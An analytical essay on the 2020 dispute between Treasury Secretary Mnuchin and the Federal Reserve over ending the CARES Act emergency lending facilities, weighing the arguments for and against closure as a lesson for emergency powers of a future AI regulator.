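# The 2020 dispute over ending the Federal Reserve's CARES Act lending programs, and what it implies for emergency powers over AI

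## The 2020 lending programs and how they were ended

In November 2020 the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, declined to extend five emergency lending programs that the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or "the Fed") had opened during the COVID-19 pandemic, and he asked the Fed to return the unused public money behind them. The Fed said publicly that it would have kept the programs open, but it complied, and in December Congress barred it from restarting most of them. The dispute is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments may eventually have an AI overseer, meaning a public or publicly supervised body with power over the developers of the most capable AI systems. Such a body would probably want to issue emergency orders, which are binding instructions to halt, restrict or withdraw a system at short notice. Any emergency measure needs a rule for who decides that the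 danger has passed and who decides what happens if it returns. Under the rule for emergency lending in 2020, the Treasury and the Fed shared the decision, and they disagreed about it publicly.

### How the lending worked

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy, investors sold what they could for cash. Kent Hiteshew, a Fed official, later testified that investors pulled over $41 billion out of the market for state and city debt in less than three weeks, and that most state and local governments became effectively unable to borrow. Senator Pat Toomey read that testimony aloud at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 1 December 2020 (transcript published as *The Quarterly CARES Act Report to Congress*, 2021). He said the markets where companies borrow were also close to freezing.

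The Fed normally responds to a panic by lending to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it also lend to firms and markets outside banking, in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and with the Treasury Secretary's approval. *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV of the CARES* (Scott, Labonte and colleagues, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the conditions. Five of the Fed's governors must find that such circumstances exist. The lending must be broadly based and intended to keep credit moving through the financial system, not to save a particular company from failure. The Fed must take enough security to protect taxpayers from losses, and no program can be permanent. Congress added or tightened many of these conditions in 2010, after the Fed had used Section 13(3) heavily in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. According to Brookings'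 *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities?* (2020), the Secretary must approve a new program before it opens, and Congress wanted the Fed and the Treasury to collaborate in this way.

The requirement that loans be secured was hard to meet in 2020. The Fed proposed to buy the bonds of ordinary companies, buy loans to mid-sized firms, and lend to states and cities. It had done nothing like this since the 1930s, and some of these borrowers had no securities to pledge as collateral. The Fed therefore asked the Treasury to take the first losses.

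Once the governors had voted and the Secretary had approved, a Federal Reserve Bank (one of the Fed's twelve regional banks) set up a separate company called a special-purpose vehicle, or SPV. The Treasury invested public money in the SPV, known as the Treasury equity. The Fed supplied the money for the SPV to make loans or buy bonds, and the SPV charged interest and fees. If borrowers failed to repay, the Treasury equity covered the losses first, and the Fed lost money only after that equity ran out. The Federal Reserve Act does not let the Fed buy corporate bonds directly, but the SPV could buy them because it was legally a separate company. The Fed still controlled the SPV and included it in its own consolidated balance sheet.

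A little equity could support a lot of lending. Suppose the Treasury invests $25 billion and the Fed accepts equity worth 10% of the loans. The SPV can then lend up to $250 billion. If 4% of that is lost, the Treasury bears the whole $10 billion loss. If 12% is lost, the Treasury bears $25 billion of the $30 billion loss and the Fed bears the remaining $5 billion. The five programs together had the same ten-to-one ratio, with $195 billion of Treasury money behind an announced capacity of $1.95 trillion, by Scott and colleagues' count.

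By the same ratio, withdrawing a billion dollars of Treasury equity removes ten billion dollars of potential lending, unless the Fed is willing to take more risk on its own account. Brookings argued that the Fed could have done so, because no statute requires the Treasury to contribute money. Mnuchin's request for the return of the money therefore mattered separately from his refusal to extend the programs. A later Secretary could have agreed to reopen a program with a signature, but without equity the program could have lent much less.

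### Five programs in dispute, and four others

The Fed calls such a program a "facility". Most of the Treasury equity came from the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act, or CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020. The five programs that drew on this money are the CARES Act facilities. Two of them dealt in corporate bonds. The Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility offered to buy new bonds and loans directly from the companies issuing them, but had bought none by the end of November 2020. The Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility bought bonds that were already trading and funds that held such bonds.

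The Municipal Liquidity Facility bought short-term debt from states, counties with at least 500,000 residents and cities with at least 250,000. It also accepted some smaller cities and counties in states that had few large ones. The Main Street Lending Program bought five-year loans that banks had made to businesses and nonprofits with up to 15,000 employees or up to $5 billion in revenue. Borrowers paid no interest for the first year and no principal for the first two. The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, or TALF, made three-year loans to investors who bought newly issued asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid from a pool of debts such as car loans, student loans and credit card balances.

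The figures below come from Scott and colleagues, who give a single line for the two corporate bond programs.

| Program | Treasury equity pledged | Announced limit on lending | Outstanding on 30 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (both programs) | $75 billion | $750 billion | $14.1 billion |
| TALF | $10 billion | $100 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Main Street | $75 billion | $600 billion | $16.5 billion |
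| Municipal Liquidity Facility | $35 billion | $500 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Total | $195 billion | $1,950 billion | $41.1 billion |

The figures in the last column are much smaller than those in the column before it. That could mean that the programs had failed to attract borrowers, or that they had worked as a backstop, a standing offer to lend that can calm a market even if few borrowers use it. The side people took in November depended a good deal on which explanation they believed.

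Mnuchin treated four other emergency programs quite differently. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities Authorized* (2020), he asked the Fed to extend these by 90 days:

- the Commercial Paper Funding Facility, for the market in short-term corporate debt;
- the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, for the large securities firms that trade directly with the Fed;
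- the Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility, for funds that many people use much like bank accounts;
- the Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility, for lenders making government-guaranteed loans to small businesses.

According to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Seeks to Wind Down Emergency Credit Facilities* (2020), only two of the four programs had Treasury money behind them, the ones for commercial paper and money market funds. That money predated the pandemic and came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), which the Treasury originally held to steady the value of the dollar abroad. Congress had put the CARES Act money in the same fund, so people began calling the older money the "core" ESF. The core ESF provided $20 billion for these programs, which is why the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* gives a total of $215 billion in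 Treasury backing, compared with $195 billion for the CARES Act facilities alone.

So the source of its money determined each program's group, and the sorting seems to have been somewhat accidental. Scott and colleagues note that nobody ever stated why some programs got CARES Act money and others got older money, even though the Fed had announced all of them at around the same time.

### Three end dates

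By November three separate rules bore on when the CARES Act facilities would stop.

The CARES Act itself contained a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power or program on a set date unless it is renewed. Under Section 4029, on 31 December 2020 "the authority provided under this subtitle" (the part of the Act that contained the lending money) "to make new loans, loan guarantees, or other investments shall terminate". Only Congress could move the date. Existing loans and investments could still be modified or restructured after it, but not forgiven. PocketLaw's *Termination of authority* has a fuller text of this early version of the section. The current version, in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9063*, omits the word "new".

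Each program also had its own closing date, set in its term sheet, the document in which the Fed published who could borrow, on what conditions and until when. For most of the programs this date was originally the end of September 2020. In July the Fed moved it to 31 December with Mnuchin's approval, as Bloomberg's *Fed Extends Emergency Programs Three Months to End of Year* (2020) reported. The choice of 31 December is only weak evidence that both agencies already thought Section 4029 applied to the programs and picked the last day the law allowed, because programs with no CARES Act money in them had closing dates on or around the same day.

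The term sheets were subject to the Fed's regulation on emergency lending, which Scott and colleagues describe as permitting extensions of six months at a time, and only with the Treasury Secretary's approval. The 90 days that Mnuchin offered the other four programs was well within that limit. Without Section 4029, the Fed and the Treasury could have agreed to extend all nine programs into the middle of 2021, provided that five governors still found the circumstances unusual and exigent.

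Because extending the programs required his agreement, Mnuchin had termination authority, the power to end an emergency measure either by ordering its end or by refusing to extend it. In his case, it was the power to refuse an extension. He did not need to issue an order, find that the emergency was over, or persuade the Fed, because the programs would close on 31 December if he did nothing. The Fed could not keep them open on its own, although it ran them and they lent its money.

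Nobody had settled how the date in the CARES Act related to the dates in the term sheets. Mnuchin read Section 4029 as stopping the SPVs from lending after the end of the year. Brookings and the House Oversight Committee Democrats, in a memo, read it as stopping only new investments by the Treasury.

### The $455 billion

Mnuchin said that returning the unused funds would let Congress re-appropriate $455 billion, more than the Treasury had committed to the Fed's programs.

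Congress had appropriated $500 billion. Up to $46 billion was for direct Treasury loans to passenger airlines, cargo airlines and businesses important to national security. That left $454 billion for the Fed's programs, plus anything the direct loans did not use. The Treasury committed $195 billion to the five facilities and never assigned the other $259 billion to any program. ABA Banking Journal reported that the facilities had lent only $25 billion by the time of the letter.

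In the letter, Mnuchin divided the $455 billion into $429 billion of excess funds for the Fed's facilities and $26 billion of unused direct-loan money. Taking $429 billion from $454 billion would leave $25 billion in place, the same as the amount then on loan. The facilities would keep about a dollar of Treasury equity for each dollar they had lent, where the original design needed about ten cents. By 30 December, lending had risen to $41.1 billion. Main Street accounted for some of the increase. Mnuchin told the Senate on 1 December that it had done only $10 billion, and it finished the month with $16.5 billion outstanding. Even against the higher total, $25 billion would have covered losses of about 60%, so the request did not leave existing loans short of protection.

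The direct-loan figure matches less closely. If $26 billion of the $46 billion was unused, the Treasury had lent or promised about $20 billion, but Scott and colleagues count nearly $22 billion in approved loans at the end of the year. When they tried to reconstruct the full $455 billion from public data, they got slightly less than $454 billion. Differences in timing could explain these small gaps.

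Most of the $429 billion had never left the Treasury. Scott and colleagues put the Treasury's outstanding loans and investments under the CARES Act at $104.5 billion in October, so the SPVs can have held no more than that. The rest was money that the Treasury had promised but not yet paid in, or had never promised, so its "return" meant giving up a claim.

The request also did not free up $455 billion in the federal budget. The government's budget accounts record a loan at its expected cost after repayment, and lenders usually get most of their money back. When Congress passed the CARES Act, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the whole $500 billion would add just $1 billion to the deficit. In October 2020, it estimated that a Senate proposal to take back the leftover Fed money would save nothing. Congress was free to spend $455 billion on grants to small businesses, as Mnuchin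 was urging, but the grants would have added $455 billion to the deficit whether or not the Fed gave anything back.

### From the letter to the closures

Mnuchin sent his letter to Fed Chair Jerome Powell on 19 November. This was sixteen days after the election in which Joe Biden defeated Donald Trump, and two months before Biden would take office and bring in his own Treasury Secretary.

Mnuchin wrote that he had been personally involved in drafting the relevant part of the CARES Act, and that Congress had intended the authority to make new loans or buy new assets, "either directly or indirectly", to expire at the end of the year. He also made an economic argument. ABA Banking Journal quotes him as saying that "financial conditions have responded" and that borrowers had made only limited use of the programs.

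He thought the Fed was unlikely to need the programs again. If it did, he said, it could ask the Treasury Secretary for approval, and the money could come from the core ESF, to the extent the law permitted, or from a new appropriation by Congress. This amounted to a restart rule, a rule about who must agree before an ended measure, or one like it, can be used again. The rule was fairly permissive and lasted a little over five weeks.

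The Fed answered within minutes, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Mnuchin-Powell Split Shows Rare Discord as Economy Struggles* (2020). In a short statement, it said it would prefer to keep the "full suite" of emergency programs as a "backstop for our still-strained and vulnerable economy". Treasury Secretaries and Fed Chairs usually settle their differences in private, so even this mild public disagreement was unusual. Tony Fratto, a former Treasury official, called the split "a significant and disturbing breach".

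The contest was short. On Friday 20 November, Powell (2020), in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, agreed to work out arrangements for returning the unused money "in connection with their year-end termination". He accepted that the CARES Act gave the Treasury Secretary sole authority over its investments in Fed programs. But he was careful not to say whether he thought the law required the programs to stop lending, writing only that Mnuchin had "indicated" as much. He also noted that the older money in the ESF remained available.

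The change of administration affected the whole dispute. In Axios' *Emergency Fed lending programs to expire under Mnuchin*, Krishna Guha of the research firm Evercore ISI argues that Mnuchin asked for the money back to make sure that Biden's Treasury Secretary would not have it. Mnuchin told CNBC the same day that the decision was "not a political issue" and that plenty of capacity remained, as much as $800 billion if the government drew on the ESF. Soon afterwards the press reported that Biden would nominate Janet Yellen, Powell's predecessor as Fed Chair, to succeed Mnuchin. Brookings thought there was a strong legal case that she could reverse his decision on 20 January, so the letter had arguably suspended the programs for only three weeks.

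On 30 November the Federal Reserve (2020) extended several programs outside the CARES Act group by 90 days, to 31 March 2021, as Mnuchin had offered. The next day Mnuchin and Powell appeared together before the Senate Banking Committee.

Mnuchin had brought a copy of the CARES Act and read from Section 4029. The printed transcript quotes him reading "the authority provided under this subtitle" and "shall terminate", with an ellipsis in place of the statute's words about "new loans, loan guarantees, or other investments". The legal disagreement was mostly about those words. He called the section "very clear" and said that any other reading would have let him commit the $500 billion up front and lend it out forever. Asked how many businesses would close as a result, he replied that his was "a legal decision, not an economic decision", and that Congress could reauthorize the money if it wished.

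Senator Robert Menendez disputed this account. He said that when the Congressional Oversight Commission, which Congress had created to oversee the CARES Act money, questioned the Treasury, Mnuchin had not claimed that the law required him to end the programs. He had said that he did not think they were needed. Menendez entered the Treasury's written answers of 16 October into the record. Mnuchin replied that nobody had asked him about the December date. He may well have believed both that the programs had done their job and that the law ended them. But his letter had given the economic reason alongside the legal one, so "not an economic decision" seems to me an overstatement, at least as a description of how he had presented it twelve days earlier.

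The two men also argued about where the money would go. Menendez read out Section 4027 of the Act, which sends leftover funds to the Treasury's general fund (the government's main account) on 1 January 2026. He asked Powell not to return anything until Congress had an assurance that it would stay in the ESF. Mnuchin answered that Section 4003 governed the proceeds and that he had no discretion. Scott and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two provisions. The Treasury had borrowed most of the money it invested, so a repayment from the Fed would first pay off that borrowing, without necessarily reducing the amount the Treasury could draw on until 2026.

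Powell stayed out of the legal argument. He told the senators that the Fed "would have left facilities in place to be backstops" and that central banks generally would have done the same, but that the decision about the CARES Act money was entirely the Secretary's. The senators split by party. Toomey and other Republicans praised Mnuchin for closing the programs on time, while Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused him of sabotaging the economy as he left office.

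Congress then decided the question itself, in a relief package signed into law on 27 December. The law withdrew $429 billion of the CARES Act money, leaving $71 billion of the original $500 billion to support existing loans and investments and to pay for administration and oversight. It also barred the Fed from reviving four of the five facilities in their existing form, with some room left for TALF. The $429 billion exactly matches the Fed portion of Mnuchin's request. Scott and colleagues could not work out from the Treasury's accounts why Congress chose that sum, and they suggest that the match is "perhaps" a coincidence. The law also meant that Yellen could not undo the letter in January. The Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Title IV Financial Assistance Ends* (2021) concludes that only a future act of Congress could bring the barred programs back.

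Four of the facilities stopped making new loans or purchases on 31 December 2020, as planned. Main Street stayed open until 8 January 2021 so that the Fed could finish processing applications it had received before 14 December. The extension was practical, since a bank had to arrange each loan before the program could buy its share, but it kept a CARES Act facility open past the date on which Mnuchin had said the law required lending to end.

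Returning the money took longer. The Fed and the Treasury were still negotiating how far to reduce the Treasury's investments in the SPVs when Scott and colleagues completed their report on 6 January, two weeks before the change of administration.

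## The case for ending the programs on schedule

Some Republicans already wanted to close the CARES Act facilities before Mnuchin wrote his letter. Toomey told a Senate hearing on 10 November that the programs had done their job and that the Fed should wind them down soon (Hill 2020, *GOP Senator Urges End To Fed's COVID-19 Lending Facilities*). Senator Tom Cotton, another Republican, said on 20 December that his party's relief bill that summer had contained a version of the same idea (Congressional Record 2020). So the wish to limit the programs probably predated Biden's victory, although the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said that Toomey's December proposal went far beyond the summer one.

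Toomey, Mnuchin and Mike Crapo, the Republican who chaired the Banking Committee, argued that the programs had succeeded and that Congress should decide how to spend the leftover money. They feared that open-ended programs would become a source of cheap credit for political favourites. They also saw the end date as part of the deal under which Congress had granted the money.

### Had the programs done their job?

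At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 1 December, Crapo read from the Fed's latest Financial Stability Report, which credited the announcement of the corporate and municipal programs with rapid improvements in those markets, well before the programs opened. Since then, companies outside finance had issued more than $1 trillion in new bonds, and states and cities more than $250 billion in debt. Private investors had bought almost all of it. Spreads on asset-backed securities (the extra interest that investors demand over safer debt) had narrowed considerably. Toomey added that, according to business surveys, almost no creditworthy borrower was going without credit.

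On Toomey's view, low use of the programs showed that they had succeeded, because private lenders had come back. American Action Forum's *A New Congressional COVID-19 Relief Bill and The Federal Reserve's Emergency Lending*, a think-tank commentary that also favoured closure, treated low use as a failure, arguing that the Fed had struggled to distribute the money and that other bodies could use it better. Both readings support closing the programs, and each may be right about some of them. Toomey's account fits the corporate bond programs fairly well, while the think tank's is a better fit for Main Street, which could help a business only by financing a loan to it.

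Neither Toomey nor Mnuchin claimed that the economy had recovered. Mnuchin wrote in his letter that parts of it were "still severely impacted and in need of additional fiscal support". Toomey, in a floor speech in the Congressional Record (2020) for 1 December, said that the pandemic had devastated travel, hotels, restaurants and entertainment. But he distinguished a shortage of credit from a shortage of income. Emergency lending can solve the problem of a firm that can repay a loan but cannot find a lender. If a firm has lost its customers and cannot repay, it is insolvent, and another loan only adds to its debts. Mnuchin said of restaurants that they "need grants. They do not need loans." Powell partly agreed, and told the senators that some businesses needed direct help more than a loan through a Fed facility.

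Crapo's evidence also supports keeping the programs. If markets recovered on the announcement, before the Fed had lent anything, then the promise to lend had calmed investors, and Mnuchin was proposing to withdraw that promise. Toomey answered that the news of the closure had not disrupted any market as far as he could tell. But he was speaking only twelve days after the letter, when the programs were still open and investors could still hope that Yellen would revive them.

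The pandemic was also getting worse. In the Congressional Record (2020) for 19 December, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, described an "ongoing five-alarm national crisis", with about 3,000 deaths a day and 885,000 new unemployment claims in a week. Toomey could fairly reply that a weak labour market did not mean credit markets had frozen, and that the economy had beaten most forecasts. Unemployment had fallen to 6.9% by October, when many economists had doubted it would fall below 10% by the end of the year. But Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, suggested at the hearing that enough evictions and business failures could lead to losses for lenders. The December evidence showed that credit markets were working, but not that they would get through the winter without a backstop.

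### Who should spend what was left?

If the remaining problem was lost income, the remedy was public spending. Toomey said that choosing which industries to subsidise was fiscal policy, and so a matter for "the politically accountable branches of government", Congress and the President, rather than a central bank. Mnuchin wanted Congress to put another $300 billion into the Paycheck Protection Program, which made forgivable loans to small businesses.

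This principle applies most clearly to the $259 billion that the Treasury had never assigned to any program. A Secretary who kept that money could have committed it without another vote in Congress.

Mnuchin asked for more than the unassigned money, however. The other $170 billion of the $429 billion was equity that the Treasury had already pledged to the five facilities. He could have returned the unassigned money and left the facilities fully backed. Whether they still needed the $170 billion depends on whether they should have kept lending, so the principle that Congress controls spending cannot settle that part of the request.

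The argument is even weaker as a matter of budgeting. Taking back the money saved nothing in the budget, so Congress did not have to choose between backing the facilities and paying for grants. Crapo also mentioned using the money to reduce the national debt, but most of it was still unspent, so giving it up would have repaid little borrowing.

The transfer may still have helped politically. McConnell presented the relief package as responsible because it reused more than $560 billion of unspent CARES Act money, including some from outside the Fed's programs. Schumer said that twenty Republican senators had not wanted to spend anything more. Some of them probably found it easier to vote for a bill that appeared to reuse old money. Toomey (2020) said in *Coronavirus*, a Senate speech of 20 December, that Republicans in a bipartisan group of eight had persuaded the Democrats to accept the transfer,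 and that it became one of the foundations of the final bill. If so, returning the money helped Congress pass the grants even though it did not fund them.

### From emergency credit to favoured borrowers

Toomey worried most that the programs would turn the Fed into "an allocator of credit and America's biggest commercial bank". He told reporters in mid-December that stopping the next Treasury Secretary and the Fed from relaunching the programs was "the most important thing to me" in the relief package, according to Roll Call's *Toomey digs in on ‘redundant’ Fed facilities provision* (2020).

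Toomey's main example was the Heroes Act, a relief bill that the Democratic House had passed. By his account, it would have required the Municipal Liquidity Facility to lend to states and cities for ten years at 0.25% interest, and dropped the requirement that borrowers attest that they could not get credit elsewhere. Toomey noted in a written statement of 21 December, printed in the Congressional Record's *United States–Mexico Economic Partnership Act* (2020), that the existing program bought debt lasting up to three years.

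The change in terms matters because an emergency lender that charges more than a healthy market loses its customers when the market recovers, so the program shrinks without anyone having to close it. If the lender charges less than the market, it keeps those customers and attracts new ones. Suppose a state could borrow $1 billion privately at 2%, paying $20 million a year in interest. If the Fed lent it the same amount at 0.25%, the state would pay $2.5 million and receive a subsidy worth $17.5 million a year. It would then have good reason to borrow from the Fed whether or not there was an emergency. Toomey described this as turning the Fed from the lender of last resort into the lender of first resort.

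Cheap credit also gives the lender leverage over borrowers. Toomey said that some Democrats wanted to attach conditions to loans, for example to encourage unionisation or change the make-up of company boards. A one-page Republican summary of the December provisions, Akin Gump's *Rescission of Unused CARES Act Funds and Termination of Temporary Emergency Lending*, warned of a "slush fund" for indebted states and for favoured businesses such as green energy companies. The summary gave no example of such a loan.

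This worry rests on a general theory about why emergency programs outlast emergencies. The people who borrow cheaply know what they would lose if a program closed, so they lobby to keep it. The cost is spread over far more people, who each lose very little, and few of them notice. Officials also have a reason to wait, because everyone can see the mistake if they close a program too early and a crisis follows, while the harm from closing it a year late is hard to detect. Powell told the senators that the Fed would use its tools until the danger had well and truly passed. That is a sensible attitude for a central banker, but some danger remains in most years, so this standard could keep programs open long after the emergency ends.

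There was some evidence of this pressure from both parties in 2020. Menendez told Mnuchin that no member of the committee had suggested closing the programs at his earlier appearances, and that most, including the Republicans Crapo and Thom Tillis, had urged him to change the programs to give more relief. The terms did loosen somewhat, with Main Street's minimum loan falling to $100,000 at the end of October. Menendez was criticizing Mnuchin's change of course, but his account also supports Toomey's prediction that legislators would keep asking for easier credit as long as a program existed.

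The Heroes Act is weaker evidence than Toomey suggested. The Senate never passed it. If it had become law, the elected branches would have made the decision, as he said they should, and no end date in an earlier law could have stopped them. His argument works only if the danger was that a new Secretary and the Fed would loosen the terms on their own authority.

Schumer thought that existing law prevented this. He pointed out that a new program would need a true emergency, as well as the support of Powell and the Fed's Board, which he called "a conservative body". He concluded that Toomey's proposal "tries to solve a problem that doesn't exist". The lending record gives him some support. The facilities had only about 2% of their announced limit outstanding at the end of December, so any political pressure on the Fed had led to little lending.

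Toomey answered that the pressure was itself harmful. Even if the Fed refused every request from a governor or senator, whichever party it disappointed might attack it. If that weakened the Fed's independence, it would also weaken the safeguard Schumer was relying on. With an end date in the law, the Fed does not have to keep refusing. This is a reasonable argument for having a date, but it depends on a prediction about the Biden administration that nobody could test, because Congress closed the programs first.

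### The end date as a bargain

If a program has an end date, its supporters must win a vote in Congress to extend it, and the program closes if Congress deadlocks. Without an end date, its opponents would need a majority to close it, and would probably have to overcome a veto. Officials and borrowers who want an expiring program to continue can still make their case, but Congress makes the decision.

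A legislature may therefore grant more power if that power has an end date. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0, although many Democrats distrusted Mnuchin, who would control the money. Cotton read some of their remarks back to them at the December hearing. Biden had called the fund a "$500 billion slush fund" and a "blank check", and Brown, Menendez and Elizabeth Warren had made similar complaints. By December these Democrats wanted the programs to continue under Yellen, and Republicans who had voted to give Mnuchin the money wanted to keep it from her. Each party trusted its own Treasury secretary with the discretion. In March neither party knew who would win the election, and an end date three weeks before the next presidential term protected both. That would have been a good reason to choose 31 December, although nobody in the debate gave it.

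Mnuchin thought the bargain also mattered for the next crisis. In the Treasury Department's release on his letter, he said he hoped Congress would "show similar trust" in future Fed Chairs and Treasury Secretaries. If officials keep temporary powers past the agreed date, legislators will probably grant less power next time, or grant it more slowly.

It is harder to establish how firm the bargain was. Toomey, one of two Republican senators in the negotiations, said that nobody there had thought the programs "were meant to be indefinite". Every Republican on the Banking Committee signed a letter saying that Congress had intended the programs to stop by the end of 2020. These recollections come from one side, and most date from after the dispute began. They also support Toomey's case less than he wanted. Section 13(3) already ruled out permanent programs, so a senator could have expected the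 lending to be temporary without agreeing that it must stop on 31 December.

A date chosen in March 2020 also could not reflect the state of the pandemic in December. Mnuchin replied that Congress could extend it. Toomey likewise said that if markets were in danger again, the Treasury and the Fed should come back to Congress and ask. Cotton noted that Congress had acted in both 2008 and 2020. But it acted in March 2020 because markets were already collapsing, and the next relief package took most of the year, while the run on municipal debt in March had taken less than three weeks. McConnell said the package could have passed in July, and Schumer said it should have passed months earlier, each blaming the other for the delay.

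Mnuchin's extension of the other four programs is a problem for his side too. If healthy markets were a reason to close the corporate bond programs, they were also a reason to close the commercial paper program, which he extended. He told the hearing that he had extended the four "in deference" to Powell. Toomey's fear of favouritism might explain part of the difference, since the four mostly supported financial firms and short-term markets, where there is less room to reward a state or an industry. But it does not explain why TALF closed, since TALF also supported a financial market. Only the bargain over the CARES Act money explains which of the nine programs closed and which continued.

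The 90-day extensions also show that emergency lending can stay temporary without a single end date. With short renewals, officials have to review current conditions every few months and justify continuing. But the Treasury Secretary and the Fed would have decided on each renewal, and Toomey did not want to leave that decision to them after January.

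## The case for keeping the programs open

The Fed was willing to keep making that decision every few months. In its statement of 19 November, it said it "would prefer" that all the programs "continue to serve their important role". Both Bloomberg News' *Mnuchin asks Fed to return unused stimulus funds to Treasury* and a Democratic staff memo, the House Financial Services Committee's *Oversight of the Treasury Department's and Federal Reserve's Pandemic Response* (2020), quote this wording. The Fed evidently thought the programs were still useful, even though they were lending very little by November.

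Robert Kaplan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, had told Bloomberg Television earlier the same day that it was "critical" for the programs to run past the end of the year. Powell was more careful at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 1 December. He accepted Mnuchin's authority over the CARES Act money but told Senator Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, that any central banker would call it "premature to be pulling back support for the economy".

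The Fed valued the programs mainly as protection against another panic, while many Democrats, including Sinema, Menendez and Brown, wanted them kept open so that more businesses and cities could borrow. These aims conflict to some extent, because a lender that wants to avoid competing with private lenders in normal times has to charge more than most borrowers are willing to pay.

### How an unused program can help

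In a panic, an investor may sell a city's debt even though she thinks the city is sound, because she expects other investors to sell or fears that nobody will lend to the city when its debt falls due. A standing offer from the Fed to lend to the city removes much of that fear. If the city can always borrow from the Fed at 3.4%, say, it can repay her on time, and it has no reason to pay private lenders more than 3.4%. Investors return and compete to lend, which pushes the rate below the Fed's, so the city borrows from them and the Fed lends nothing.

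Hiteshew, the Fed official, applied this reasoning to the Municipal Liquidity Facility in his September testimony to the Congressional Oversight Commission (2020). He said the Fed judged the program by the state of the market and by whether governments could borrow, not by how much the program lent. The Fed had set the program's rates above what governments paid in normal times so that they would turn to private lenders first.

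The program's only two loans by October fit this design. Illinois borrowed $1.2 billion for one year at 3.36%. That was nearly double the 1.78% it had paid in November 2019, but less than investors had charged it in mid-May. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority asked for private bids in August and received 20 from 10 banks, at an average of 2.79%. It instead borrowed $450.7 million from the Fed at 1.93%, which saved it just under $4 million a year but was more than the 1.32% it had paid in January, before the pandemic. Washington State, Chicago and Nashville did not use the program because they found they could borrow more cheaply from private lenders.

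Powell's written testimony to the Senate described a similar pattern in other lending programs. The Fed bought about $370 million of corporate bonds a day in the first week of direct purchases in June, but only about $20 million a day by late November. It planned to speed up again if the market deteriorated. TALF's interest rates were attractive to borrowers in a stressed market but not in a normal one.

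Low use therefore does not show whether a program works. The Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility had made no purchases by late November, and no company had expressed interest. Both a very successful backstop and a program that nobody needed would have gone unused in this way. To tell them apart, one has to look at what happened to prices and private lending, as economists later did.

The argument is also less convincing for Main Street. In his testimony, Powell described the program partly as a backstop for firms that might need credit later. But mid-sized firms mostly borrow from banks, so there was no large group of bondholders for the Fed to reassure. A bank also had to keep part of every Main Street loan and would probably still turn away a firm it expected to fail.

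The Fed may also have been doing more than a backstop required. All four members of the Oversight Commission, including both Democrats, concluded in October that the Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility should stop buying bonds, because large, creditworthy companies could already borrow at lower rates than before the pandemic. The Fed could have stopped buying and still kept the program open, promising to resume purchases if the market froze.

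### The Oversight Commission's split

Bond Case Briefs' *Clash Over Municipal Loan Program Delays Stimulus Report* (2020) reported that a disagreement over the municipal program delayed the Commission's monthly report for weeks. When the report appeared on 15 October, all four members accepted that the program had calmed the market and provided an emergency backstop, but they disagreed about whether it should continue.

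The two Democratic appointees, Representative Donna Shalala and former Elizabeth Warren aide Bharat Ramamurti, said that closing the program at the end of the year would endanger the recovery, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Democrats Want Extension of Fed Muni Facility; Republicans Balk* (2020). The Republicans, Toomey and Representative French Hill, opposed an extension. The Bond Buyer's *Congressional coronavirus watchdogs disagree on the future of the MLF* adds that the members also split along party lines over the program's interest rates and whether the Fed should act as a lender of last resort at all.

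Local governments wanted easier terms as well as more time. Marion Gee, president of the Government Finance Officers Association, asked the Fed to make the rate "as low as possible", according to Bond Case Briefs' *Senator Toomey Pushing to Wind Down Municipal Liquidity Facility* (2020). The changes favored by the National Association of Counties (NACo) included lower rates, ten years to repay, and access for more cities, counties, territories and tribes. NACo presented these as the Commission's recommendations in *Congressional Oversight Commission (COC) Releases New Report on Municipal Liquidity Facility*, but the Commission had only discussed them, and its members disagreed about their merits.

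These requests reflected a reasonable complaint about fairness. The Fed paid market prices for existing corporate bonds with up to five years left to run. It lent to states and cities for at most three years, charging investment-grade borrowers 1 to 3.3 percentage points above a benchmark rate and those that had fallen below investment grade 5.4 points above it. Several commissioners drew this contrast, according to the House Financial Services Committee memo. But when the Fed buys an existing bond, it pays the bondholder and lends nothing new to the company. The Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility is a closer comparison, because it offered companies loans of up to four years at a rate based on market conditions, plus a 1% fee. Compared with those terms, the municipal terms look less harsh, though still somewhat stricter.

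The requests for easier terms weakened the Democrats' case for an extension. If the program was a successful backstop, few governments needed to borrow from it and there was little reason to cut its rates. Ten-year loans would have helped New York City and Alameda County in California, which had both turned the program down because they wanted longer to repay. But that kind of lending covers a budget shortfall, and it would have continued long after investors had calmed down. The Democrats had a stronger argument for extending the program on its existing terms, which would have kept the protection without making the Fed a source of cheap money.

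### What would another panic cost?

Supporters of an extension thought that closing too early was the worse mistake. A little-used program has some staff and legal costs but exposes the Treasury to few losses. If a panic began after the programs had closed, states and companies might again be unable to borrow. According to Hiteshew, interest rates on municipal debt rose by more than 2.25 percentage points in nine trading days in March. Powell told the senators that governments had usually regretted doing too little in past crises. He was mainly discussing relief spending, but he said that the Fed had tried to follow the same lesson.

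By this argument, an extension is worthwhile if *p* × *D* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a new panic during the extension, *D* is the extra damage if the programs are closed when it starts, and *c* is the cost of keeping them open. Suppose, for illustration, that three more months would cost $500 million and that a panic would do $50 billion more damage if the programs were closed. The extension would then be worthwhile if the chance of a panic were above 1%.

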